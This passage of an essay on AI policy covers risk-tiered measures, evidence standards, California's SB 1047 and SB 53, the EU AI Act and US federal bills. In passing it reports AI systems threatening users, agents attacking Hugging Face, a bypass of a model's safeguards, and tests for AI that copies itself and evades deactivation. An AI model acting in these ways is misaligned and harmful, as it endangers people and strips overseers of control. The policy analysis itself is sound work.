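| Even if the risk is negligible | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside audits, government testing teams, cyber and biological defences | Staff and paperwork | It may lead to stricter rules, or reassure people without making them safer |
| If a stated danger sign appears | Power to halt a model that has escaped or could help make a weapon | Small until the sign appears, then possibly huge | The sign may come too late |
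| Only if the risk is substantial | Licensing, limits on publishing model weights, a pause | Delayed benefits and less competition | It makes everyone pay for a disputed belief |

Defences are the easiest measures to justify because people can support them without agreeing about superintelligence. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA can stop a poisoner whether the recipe came from a chatbot or a textbook. Better computer security, including codes that an AI can't break, has the same advantage. In early December 2026, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The White House, however, saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

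Reports and audits cost companies more, but most proposals exempt small companies. For example, Anthropic's suggested rules would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). For a company covered because of its research budget, a hypothetical $10 million audit would cost at most 1% of that budget.

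Rules that take effect only if a danger sign appears can attract support from people who disagree about the risk, because they also disagree about whether the sign will appear. The best crux in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Suppose a government promises to adopt a $1 trillion measure if that happens, and the measure would remove a tenth of the risk. By the break-even calculation in the previous section, which counts only American lives, the measure is worth its cost if the risk is at least 0.3%.

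The median sceptic put the risk at 0.1%, so they would reject the measure today. They said such a finding would raise their estimate to 1%, which would make the measure worthwhile. They gave the finding only a 1% chance, so they should expect the promise to cost $10 billion. Yael, the concerned participant in the earlier example, gave it 31.5%. She should expect the same promise to cost $315 billion, which her estimate of the risk is high enough to justify. Both could therefore support the promise without changing their minds. Some sceptics would still say no, including Blake, whose estimate would rise only to 0.22%.

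A promise like this also needs someone who can enforce it. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to halt. Some warning signs may also come too late, since an AI that can evade deactivation might do so before a court orders it shut down.

Licensing, limits on open release and pauses have fewer supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, and a few members of Congress now propose a ban. The main objections are that such rules restrict freedom on the basis of disputed risk estimates, and that limits on open models strengthen the largest companies. Licensing could cause fairly little delay if the regulator approved most models within weeks, but a long pause would postpone large benefits if AI is as useful as its makers hope.

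### What the authors of two opposed forecasts agreed on

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between "AI as Normal Technology" and AI 2027, but later that year they found a good deal of it. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of AI 2027 and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to everyone's surprise, found none. Carlini then brought the two teams together and drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

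Several of the statement's eleven points refer to "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

| What they agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | When strong AGI will come (the AI 2027 authors' medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035) |
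| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether a company could build it in a laboratory, without slow feedback from real use |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much benchmark scores reveal about real jobs |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight | Whether developers fix this within about ten years or need much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important quickly follows |
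| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |
| Today's AI must not control critical systems | Whether AI could take over important decisions later, once proven safe |
| Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Nothing stated |
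| Governments need their own technical experts | Nothing stated |
| It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | Nothing stated |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether an intelligence explosion is likely at all |

Almost all the remaining disputes are about what AI will be able to do after about 2029. The two teams agree on audits and disclosure for different reasons. Audits find ordinary faults if AI is a normal technology, but if AI companies are about to automate their own research, audits and disclosure may be the only way for outsiders to learn about it in time.

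The statement's forecasts have held up less well than its policies. All the signatories expected the world in early 2029 to look much like it did in 2025. By November 2026 one of them, Lifland, thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If he is right, the two teams will soon have to argue about measures the statement doesn't mention: licensing, limits on open models and a pause. The statement has only six signatories, and none of them shares LeCun's view that the risk is negligible.

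In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) name two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and competing powers must remain stable enough to make that possible. Because these conditions are so general, it would be hard to object to either, but they also don't help a government choose between two laws.

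### How much evidence should a government need?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" measures only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Their approach is a natural response to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, but it mainly guards against acting too early.

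Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard can stop a government from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes, so other researchers couldn't learn from the incident. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use an engineer's warning in court. If the law requires every developer to record its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping no records.

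Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can count the slurs a chatbot produces, but they have more difficulty detecting the subtler prejudices that remain after a developer trains it to avoid slurs. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which covers what developers may do, from process regulation, which covers how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation. But it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces information.

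They list 15 measures of this kind, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and written shutdown procedures. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five more. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Casper and colleagues' most heated argument compares AI companies to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent decades demanding more proof. They think AI companies have the same incentive, and point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the article didn't disclose. This is a good reason to check who is calling for more evidence, but the comparison is less useful for judging extinction risk. When a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for better evidence,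 researchers had already linked smoking to a great many deaths. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction from AI, so a sceptic who asks for some isn't necessarily stalling.

The two sides have since moved closer. In July 2025 a larger group led by Bommasani, which included Narayanan and declared its industry ties, recommended that policy speed up the production of evidence. It wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms after release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect independent researchers from lawsuits. It also praised rules that specify in advance how a government will respond to particular evidence, since people who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear can still agree on the response.

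The remaining disagreement is about how much proof a ban or a licence requires. Casper and colleagues think the risk from process rules is "practically negligible", because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. Some companies worry that the paperwork will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that this could happen only if the information in it persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. That seems right but incomplete, because alarming reports can also persuade lawmakers to do something foolish.

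Process rules can't produce every kind of evidence. Incident reports will show how often AI agents escape and how quickly companies notice, but not whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### How official science reports disagreement

Governments also need someone to summarize the evidence, and the best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It uses two scales. One rates confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how much experts agree. The other rates probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very unlikely" meaning at most 10%. The panel normally gives a probability only when its confidence is fairly high.

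The *International AI Safety Report* mostly describes disagreement in prose, so readers learn what experts disagree about but can't easily compare one finding with another. Its first edition separated risks that already do harm, such as scams, from risks with partial evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, on which experts' predictions differ widely.

On the IPCC's scales, the claim that AI helps hackers would probably get high confidence. Any estimate of the probability of extinction, whether 10% or one in a million, would get low or very low confidence, and therefore no official probability. These ratings would fairly summarize the last several sections, but hurried readers may take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". A report could avoid this by publishing the range of expert estimates next to the confidence rating.

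The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of its own in August 2025. Its 40 members have a mandate to write summaries that inform policymakers without recommending policies. If the panel used the IPCC's confidence terms, officials could see which parts of the argument experts dispute, and whether they disagree because the evidence is limited or because they interpret the same evidence differently.

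### What California kept from SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the best-known attempt to legislate while the experts disagreed. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, a definition that would have included extinction as well as far smaller disasters.

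The most eminent AI researchers disagreed about the bill, so legislators could not decide how to vote just by following them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley supported it, while Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Li argued that it would hurt academic research and open models. Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

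Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Casper and colleagues quote his demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". They also quote an earlier letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told him there was "little scientific evidence" of such harms from advanced models. Newsom also objected that small, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Unlike his first objection, this was a complaint that the bill did too little.

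He then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of advisers. The group recommended more openness from companies, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A year to the day after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
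| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down the model | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, including harm from models that evade their developer's control. California kept the rules that produce information and dropped those that would have stopped a release. It also dropped the audits, even though they mainly produce information.

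In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and made the law much more like California's, and she signed it in December. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

### Europe's powers over models

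The European Union has the strongest law of this kind in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

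The Act defines systemic risk in terms of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice that explains how companies can comply lists four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control is the closest European law comes to mentioning extinction. A sceptic who finds loss of control far-fetched still has reason to support the tests because of the other three risks.

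### Washington's turn

The federal government preferred voluntary measures at first. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order intended to reduce burdensome regulation, strengthen computer systems against attack and protect American technology from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order invited developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic called it an important step.

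Ten days later the government went much further, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

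The US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was prompted by concern about hacking, not extinction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

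The government had lifted the controls by 1 July. In MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says a report by Amazon researchers led to the directive. Nearly all the public details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the flaw sound trivial. The Commerce Department didn't immediately respond to questions, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. But an outsider can object to the procedure without knowing how serious the flaw was. The government acted on a danger sign that it hadn't defined beforehand and didn't explain afterwards, so other developers couldn't tell what they had to avoid. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

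After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the administration returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee them, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding.

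Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep its models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and its oversight committee will "aim" to have met, CNA reports.

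According to iDNES.cz, Trump doesn't share the fear that AI could destroy humanity, and he insists that nobody should slow its development. Yet his accord calls for outside audits, which SB 53 left out, and for companies to monitor their models' alignment. This is good evidence that people can support such measures without believing in extinction risk. It gives less reason to expect the measures to work, because companies that miss a deadline face no penalty.

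In September Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed on the need for safety measures, and their governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Countries that compete over AI can share warnings about accidents without agreeing on how bad the worst accident could be. If they ever wanted to slow AI development together, they would probably need such a channel.

### The bills in Congress

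Congress could turn the voluntary measures into law. In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One exit poll found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters (reported in Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). This doesn't show that voters were worried about extinction. People who supported local limits on data centres were worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2026).

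The proposals differ mainly in what would allow the government to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident outside testing |
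| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | If the model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before any release, unless it approves |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Congress, by law | At once, for models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, until a review system exists |

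Anthropic's draft defines its danger sign most precisely. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department, which suspended a model on its own authority in June, would have to ask a judge to halt one. Other federal agencies couldn't suspend a model at all. The firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has done as much damage as the draft describes, but the draft covers foreseeable risk, so a judge could halt a model before the damage occurred.

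The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a danger sign written into law can fail to cover the events it was meant for. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

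Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. Licensing normally appeals to people who think the risk is substantial, but Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect make the administration's current practice official. A voluntary system can come close to licensing if companies are afraid to release a model without the government's approval, though a formal licence would at least have published criteria.

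The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Besides the pause, its sponsors want a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. The bill uses the same threshold as the European Union, 10²⁵ operations, so it would apply to many of the same models. But it would require developers that cross the threshold to stop, whereas the EU requires them to test and report. The bill therefore needs much stronger evidence than the EU's rules do.

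The SAFE AI Act combines all three kinds of measure. Unlike Lieu's bill, it would cover unreleased models, because government staff would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Commerce Department's testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to supervise AI research. Hashim and colleagues call the act the strongest of the three main bills and the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

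States' powers have been another obstacle. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but override the states' AI laws. None of the three main bills of December would override stricter state laws, but Anthropic's draft would still override some of them.

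Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and Trump could veto any it passes. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other rules would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028. Those rules are meant to keep the work of a superhuman AI researcher under human supervision, but Lifland and colleagues expect such an AI to arrive before July 2028.
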